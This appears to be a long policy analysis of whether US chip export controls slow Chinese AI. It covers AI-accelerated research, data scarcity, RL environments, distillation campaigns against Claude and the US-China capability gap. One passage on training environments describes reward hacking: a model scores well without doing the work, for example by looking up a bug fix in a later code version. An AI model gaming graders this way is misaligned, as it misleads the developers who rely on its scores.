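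METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli disagrees that this suggests AI labour is replacing hardware as a source of progress, because research compute may still have grown. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong reason to double the compute for testing them.

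In the production function, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the speed of progress, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the effect and compute for 45 percent. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by labour's 55 percent share attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI. Without extra research compute, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of progress. METR (2026) guessed the same figure in a July note.

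The difference matters for export controls. Suppose a Chinese developer had AI assistants as good as Anthropic's but no additional chips for experiments. If the assistants doubled its researchers' productivity, it would progress about 1.5 (2^0.55) times as fast as before. A company that could also double its research compute would progress twice as fast. The chip shortage would therefore remove about half of the speed-up.

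Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic could get the extra research compute at a reasonable price. If the chips had to come from paying customers or a tight market, Anthropic may have added fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Outsiders can't check this from METR's report. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

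OpenAI shows weaker signs of acceleration. Contributors to its coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. But more code does not mean proportionally more research progress, especially if researchers are waiting for experiments to finish.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. By DeepMind's account, AI assistance had not yet made compute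 less important, so a rival with few chips could not expect AI-written code to make up for the shortage.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements. Both accounts could be right if AI helps a great deal with everyday research but DeepMind needed that help just to keep progress steady as new ideas became harder to find.

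## Could data become the scarce input instead of compute?

Good data is already scarce for some skills. But developers increasingly make it by running models on chips, so a shortage would not necessarily make compute less valuable. People who say data matters most may mean that better data explains much of past progress, that human-written text is running out, or that future gains will come from specialised data such as practice tasks for AI agents. Each claim could be true without the others, and each has different consequences for export controls.

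### How much past progress came from better data?

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from improvements in training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and exam questions similar to those in benchmarks. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for one exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably still do better on questions about obscure forum posts, but nobody measures performance on these.

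Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 comparison is flawed because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training a model of the same size on more text takes more compute.

In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho also attributes much of the progress to data, but with more doubts. If software progress were tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't differ enough to explain that. Better data could explain some of the gap, and so could innovations whose benefits depend on scale. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. On the other hand, models kept improving in the year before the review with little growth in training compute, which Ho thinks is more consistent with better data than with scale-dependent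 innovations.

Millidge proposed a test that keeps compute fixed and trains old and new model designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports a similar experiment. The researchers took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of those gains.

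The two savings overlap, so together they come to about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), rather than the 44-fold they would reach if multiplied.

The models were also tiny. A 90-day GPT-6 run would have used about 80 million times as much compute, and careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which can also learn from mediocre text. Many changes to model design mainly keep large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, counting better data raises the yearly saving from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold, but data still accounts for only about 40 percent of the total gain.

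Better data probably accounts for a large part of past software progress, and possibly most of it, though nobody has shown this for frontier models. Chips still matter, because researchers find out which data is better by training models on it. But a lab that is behind can copy a finished dataset without repeating those experiments.

### Is usable text running out?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would exhaust this supply between 2026 and 2032.

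How soon data becomes the scarce input depends on how developers divide compute between model size and text. Pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training compute. Developers often use many more because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the number at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

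| Tokens per parameter | Text for a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP | Run that would use 300 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 52 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 200 | 160 trillion | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2,000 | 520 trillion | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

With 20 tokens per parameter and fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would reach the limit in a little over two years. With 200 they would reach it in about nine months, and with 2,000 they would already have passed it. (These figures treat the whole run as pre-training, so they overstate the text needed when reinforcement learning takes a large share.)

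The estimate of the stock already allows for training on good text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text helped almost as much as new text, but that further passes lost their value. This limits how strictly a developer can filter. Very strict filtering leaves so little text that the model has to read it dozens of times, and a larger collection of lower average quality then works better.

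Extra compute can also get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. They combined the predictions of several models and used much stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its data. They estimated that the standard approach would need about five times as much text to do as well. Whether this works with trillions of tokens is unknown, but if it does, a text shortage would increase developers' demand for chips.

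### What are reinforcement-learning environments, and what do they cost?

An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code. It determines which actions the model can take, such as clicking buttons or running programs, and what happens after each one. A task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result. In a copy of Airbnb, the instruction might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader would check the answer. One copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks.

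For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training environments what makes a good environment. The most common answer was resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up the fix in a later version of the code. Tasks also have to be hard but not impossible. The training method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

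Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At a 2 percent success rate, 64 attempts give a 73 percent chance of at least one success. At 0.1 percent, the chance falls to 6 percent, and the developer would need about 1,300 attempts to bring it back to 73 percent. A developer with enough chips can therefore use tasks that would be too hard for a developer with fewer.

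A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, and a rare, very complex coding task might cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 new companies that sell environments.

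Developers still spend far more on compute than on data. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the year after September 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, its compute cost nearly $10 billion a quarter, so $1 billion would have paid for about nine days. Compute is often the larger expense even for a single task. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that developers spend around $2,400 on compute to train on each task.

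But the limit on supply may be quality control rather than money. Interviewees said experts are fairly easy to find, but it is hard to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't just asking a language model for the answers. One founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up. If that remains true, a leader with ten times the follower's chips may not get ten times as many good tasks, and would then waste some of its compute advantage.

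### Can compute make up for missing data?

In reinforcement learning, people write only the tasks and graders, and compute turns that small amount of human work into a lot of training data. Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes, works similarly. For example, a developer can have a model write solutions to maths problems and keep those that a program confirms are correct.

Training on generated text can take much more compute than training on human text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer uses models of the same size for both and keeps one generated token in ten, each kept token takes about 20 operations per parameter to produce and six to train on, for a total of 26, compared with six for a token from the web. A developer with few chips would struggle to replace human text this way.

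It is still unclear how far synthetic data can replace human text in pre-training. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did not test this, and most of the datasets in its experiment were selected from the same web scrape. If synthetic data adds little, better selection will eventually stop producing gains, and the researchers warn that pre-training progress would then stall. Extra chips would also lose some of their value, and a leader's compute ratio over its rivals would give it less of an advantage.

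Chips are also a poor substitute for data that has to come from the world or that someone else owns. A model can't learn from its own attempts why a particular machine keeps breaking down, or how customers will react to a new product. Companies that own widely used software know how people work in detail that outsiders can only guess at, which is one reason AI developers have formed partnerships with them. Anthropic works with Benchling, whose software biologists use, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping tool. A country with plenty of such data could build strong specialised models with relatively few chips, and export controls would do little to stop it.

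### Does China have a data advantage?

The evidence that China has a data advantage is weak for general-purpose models. The usual argument for an advantage is based on China's huge number of internet users and its factories, but Chinese and American developers can collect much the same public web text. Chinese researchers are good at selecting this text. A Chinese team made UltraFineWeb, the newest collection in Patel's experiment, but developers in other countries can download it too.

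Users' conversations and corrections are harder to copy, but China's strategy of releasing open-weight models means its developers miss some of this data, because they don't automatically see how people use a model that another company hosts.

Chinese developers have also used American models to generate data they lacked. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). China's commerce ministry has accused the United States of trying to keep a "monopoly in computing power and data".

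A Chinese data advantage is more plausible in industry. Beijing wants cheaper AI to spread through Chinese manufacturing, and factories that use it could produce records of machines, faults and repairs that American developers can't get. Those records would help with industrial software and perhaps robots, but would probably do little for coding, hacking or AI research.

### How distillation works

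Distillation gives a follower access to data that took the leader a great deal of compute to produce. It usually goes like this:

1. The follower writes questions or tasks in an area where it wants to improve.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out wrong or poor answers.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the rest.

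Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. These contain more information than the answer alone because they show which other tokens were nearly as likely. Outsiders usually get only the teacher's text, but that can be enough to train a student.

The follower pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it. In a 2024 project that AsiaOne describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

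DeepSeek's release of R1 gives the clearest public evidence of what a student keeps. The company used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. At around 5,000 tokens each, that is only about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on a competition maths exam (AIME), a broader set of maths problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

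| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is much smaller relative to R1 than it appears in the table. The 7-billion-parameter student scores almost as well as R1 on MATH but more than 20 points lower on each of the other tests. Small students can keep a narrow skill but have trouble with the hardest problems and with questions that test knowledge.

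The estimated savings vary just as much. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA, but a hundredfold or more on MATH. Its evidence for broad ability is only indirect. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, though other improvements contributed. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI concludes that several-fold savings are possible across a broad range of skills. This is reasonable, but the Olmo comparison measures tokens and the OpenAI one measures parameters, so neither converts easily into compute savings.

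Distillation helps followers more than the leader because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. The leader can distil its best model into cheaper ones, as all the large developers do, but this doesn't improve the best model itself. The leader can also weaken followers' position by releasing its strongest models late or only to selected customers.

A student model trained by distillation still needs its own practice. Reasoning that works in many settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a lab that is trying to catch up needs training environments and the chips to use them. Distillation can make that practice more productive, because a student that has seen good solutions will succeed at tasks it used to fail every time.

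### The dispute over distillation in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek used some prompts to get Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others to get it to grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

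In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Anthropic later put the total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

In September, the US government made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote in a joint advisory that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They said that Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

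The advisory says DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates are inconsistent. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before three of the listed models, Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, existed. Those three could have helped only with later versions, and GPT-5 came out after the stated period. The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the strategy. Scale and sophistication show that the companies found distillation useful, but not that they couldn't have made progress without it.

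China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a normal technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had made a similar argument in response to Anthropic's June accusation, which he called an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

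Prominent US developers have indeed released products based on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But the Chinese developers offer those models for others to use, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to train competitors. The ministry's reply, as Xinhua reports it, also doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne.

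The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, it would close about half of a tenfold compute gap on a logarithmic scale, and other factors would have to close the rest.

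The volume of traffic is also inconclusive. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion tokens, enough to improve its post-training considerably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek may have taken more from other American models, but the Claude traffic that Anthropic found can explain only a little of its success.

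Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because extracting abilities at scale requires advanced chips. The extraction itself needs few chips, since the teacher model runs on the American company's hardware. Training a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in about 15 hours. That is less than 1 percent of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1's whole training. The follower needs most of its chips to build a capable student model before distillation and to run reinforcement learning afterwards, so chip controls limit distillation mainly by making those stages harder.

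## What does China's record under the controls show?

Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the best American models since 2023 without ever overtaking them, using a fraction of the leading companies' compute. They also used large numbers of American chips and trained partly on the outputs of American models, so their record doesn't show how they would have done if the controls had worked as intended. That weakens the argument, made by some people, that the controls failed because Chinese developers stayed close with less compute.

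### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is typical. It scored 145.1 when it came out in November 2025, below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored nearly seven months earlier.

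The gap may have narrowed in 2026. Epoch AI found that between January and May, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

Several evaluators have estimated how far individual Chinese models from 2026 lag behind the US frontier. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, used benchmarks in five fields, including some it keeps private. AISI, its British counterpart, used 70 narrow hacking tasks. A pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), estimated the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

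| Model | Released in 2026 | Measure | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | AISI's hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June | AISI's hacking tasks | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |

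The gap between the models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can train for public tests, so private tests are probably a better guide to general ability. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and has an interest in the result, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any scores.

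Kimi K3 got the most attention. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, then published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

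K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself reported. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Models whose test scores differ by 3 percent can also differ greatly on long tasks.

Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best American models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

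Even so, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. If the aim was to deny China that capability, the controls have already failed, even though the United States is still well ahead at hacking.

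### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first reached the capability the follower has now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but can differ widely if the leader has recently sped up.

Suppose the follower's best model scores 140 on some index. The leader reached 140 six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The leader has since climbed to 152. If the follower gains one point a month, it will need 12 months to reach that score.

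scaling01 found a difference of this kind. K3's score was about the same as the American frontier's five months earlier. But Anthropic had released a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, to selected customers in April 2026. On the trend up to July, Chinese models would match it around 7 March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a 90 percent interval from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The forward-looking gap matters more for export controls, because it measures how long the leader's newest capabilities stay out of the follower's reach.

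In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open models took to catch up with the leading ones, using a set of benchmarks for each period of AI development. A DeepSeek model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Among models built for agent tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each period.

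The researchers based that trend on only three periods and chose the models and benchmarks for each. K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they prefer Fable 5 for their own work.

All these gaps are measured from public release dates, so they leave out the time American companies spend testing or holding back a finished model. Cloutier and colleagues put that delay at about 218 days for GPT-4. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training than American companies do, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

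### How large is the gap in compute?

Individual American AI companies often outspend their Chinese rivals more than tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined in 2025, and Epoch AI says the gap with OpenAI is even wider. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute alone in 2024, which was 23 times what Z.ai spent in a year and 35 times what MiniMax spent.

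The gap between the two countries' largest companies may be smaller. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have much bigger budgets than MiniMax or Z.ai, as their $35 billion order for one of Nvidia's weaker chips suggests. Epoch AI says it lacks the data to compare total compute budgets properly. In April 2026 it guessed, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap had not changed much and that this explained why the capability gap had also stayed about the same. But Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, had recently said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

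More training compute does not always produce a higher-scoring model. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, and it scored five points higher on Epoch's index. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only two points higher, probably because xAI used its compute inefficiently.

For a tenfold compute gap and compute growing fourfold a year, the lag formula gave a rough estimate of 11 months if software progress is threefold a year and 7.5 months if it is tenfold. The measured average lag is seven months. If software progress is tenfold, the compute gap therefore explains almost the entire lag. If it is threefold, a seven-month lag would correspond to only a 4.3-fold compute gap, so Chinese developers must have made up a factor of 2.3 in some other way, possibly through better methods, distillation,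 or more chips than their spending suggests.

### What did DeepSeek's R1 prove?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI showed the first version of o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute in post-training.

Software progress can explain part of that tenfold difference. Most of each model's compute went into its base model, and DeepSeek's, V3, came out seven months after GPT-4o. In that time, methods would have improved about twofold if they improve threefold a year, or about fourfold if they improve tenfold a year. That leaves a 2.5- to fivefold difference, which may be due to DeepSeek's skill, distillation or an error in the guess about o1.

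R1 also cost more than many headlines implied. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, the figure that became famous. It covers only the eight weeks of final training and leaves out experiments, salaries and the cost of owning the chips.

DeepSeek had many more chips than those 2,048. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, including many H20s. If so, the final V3 run used about 4 percent of them.

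People who think the controls failed point out that a Chinese company nearly matched the best American reasoning model within months of its release. The company did this more than two years after the first rule, with a tenth of the compute, and released its own model for free.

People who think compute still matters note that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 rule. They argue that V3 is therefore evidence that this rule was badly designed, and weaker evidence about the stricter rules that followed. They also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

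Later events fit the second view better. DeepSeek has not taken the lead since R1, and its V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests in April 2026. But R1 also showed that a lead in compute can put a developer only a short time ahead when a new, easily copied method appears.

### Which American chips did Chinese developers have?

Chinese developers could use American chips bought before the rules tightened, smuggled into China, or rented from data centres abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

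The newest estimate is much higher. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million H100s. That is more than four times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-6. By the same conversion, the 140,000 chips of 2024 would draw only 0.2 gigawatts.

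The SemiAnalysis figure is hard to check because it relies partly on private sources. Its public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics, from which Nanos and colleagues infer that at least $11 billion of AI servers reached China in 2026. Some of the mismatch arises because the customs category also includes ordinary servers and countries record the origin of goods differently, but the high average price per server suggests that much of it comes from illicit shipments.

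Rented chips seem to have mattered even for the strongest Chinese model, Kimi K3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that rented Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in the model's development. Renting them was legal at the time.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's output, makes the record even harder to interpret. AsiaOne reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models, as China tried to offset its shortage of chips.

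The controls as enforced did not keep China from building strong models. We can't tell from this whether a real shortage of compute would have, because the developers of those models had access to a lot of American compute. If the 1.5-gigawatt estimate is right, the compute gap has been smaller than we would estimate from legal sales, and fully enforced controls would probably have produced a longer lag.

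There is also direct evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscribers within four days of the model's release because it didn't have enough compute to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). This fits the expectation that a chip shortage limits deployment more than it limits the training of a single model.

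### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

The best evidence that the controls prompted some of DeepSeek's engineering work is how it dealt with the H800's slow links to other chips. Its engineers limited how many machines each piece of text could be sent to during training and reserved part of every chip for managing the traffic. The controls very likely caused this work, because it would have been much less useful to a company with unrestricted chips.

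Most of DeepSeek's other innovations are harder to attribute to the controls. GRPO and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a running model needs, save compute or memory for any developer. A company short of money has the same reason to invent such methods as one short of chips. Mistral, a French company that faced no embargo, released an efficient mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a year before V3.

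Epoch AI's data allow one rough comparison at nearly equal training compute. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, trained with about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 145.3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released less than two weeks later and trained with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 139.6. The gap could mean that Chinese companies had learned to use compute more efficiently. But the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, Alibaba may have gained from distillation, and OpenAI had little reason to make a free model as good as the ones it sells.

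A better test would compare companies with similar budgets, some subject to the controls and some not, before and after October 2022. If scarcity drives efficiency, the restricted companies should have improved faster after that date, and those with the fewest chips should have improved most.

The lag limits how large the effect can have been. Even at threefold software progress, it could account for only part of the factor of 2.3. If the compute gap was about tenfold, scarcity has probably given Chinese developers a modest efficiency gain that offset only a small part of their disadvantage.

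Chip scarcity may have had more influence on what Chinese companies chose to build. According to DW, they responded to the chip curbs by prioritizing open models based on "good enough" technology. Releasing a model openly also lets other companies provide the chips to run it. In November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, while its much larger GLM-5.5 was running late. Z.ai says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models with two to three trillion parameters.

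### How many AI chips can China make?

China still makes far fewer AI chips than its developers want. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026. A 910C has roughly 80 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, so meeting that target would add the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. OpenAI alone had over three times that capacity at the end of 2025.

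China's overall chip production is growing slowly. SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, reported a monthly capacity of 1.12 million wafers (counted as eight-inch discs) in September 2026, up 10 percent in a year, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Most of those wafers become ordinary chips, so the figure is weak evidence about AI chip production. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Tao quotes, said the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto the wafers, were still a bottleneck.

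Chinese chips are closer to being good enough for inference. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the same newspaper that chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks. Developers can also run DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Huawei systems with free software. If this progress continues, the controls will do less to limit how widely China can use AI, even if its companies still need Nvidia chips for their largest training runs.

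The controls probably sped up China's shift to its own chips, but they didn't start it. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first rule. In 2026 Beijing kept most of the approved H200s out of the country to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to reduce China's access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

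### The tightening of late 2026 as a test

In November 2026, Chinese developers lost several sources of help within weeks. A new US rule restricted their access to large numbers of chips in data centres abroad, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s. OpenAI and Anthropic had also become better at blocking distillation of their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says the developers' prospects suddenly worsened.

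If compute and access to American models matter as much as supporters of the controls believe, Chinese progress should now slow noticeably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that people familiar with two of the companies expect this. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) and a CNBC report that Tao cites also predict a slowdown. The last two predictions in the table were made before the tightening.

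| Source | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Insiders, in The Business Times | Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November 2026, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Insiders, in The Business Times | Moonshot's interval between major models will grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute |
| Ahmed | Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind |
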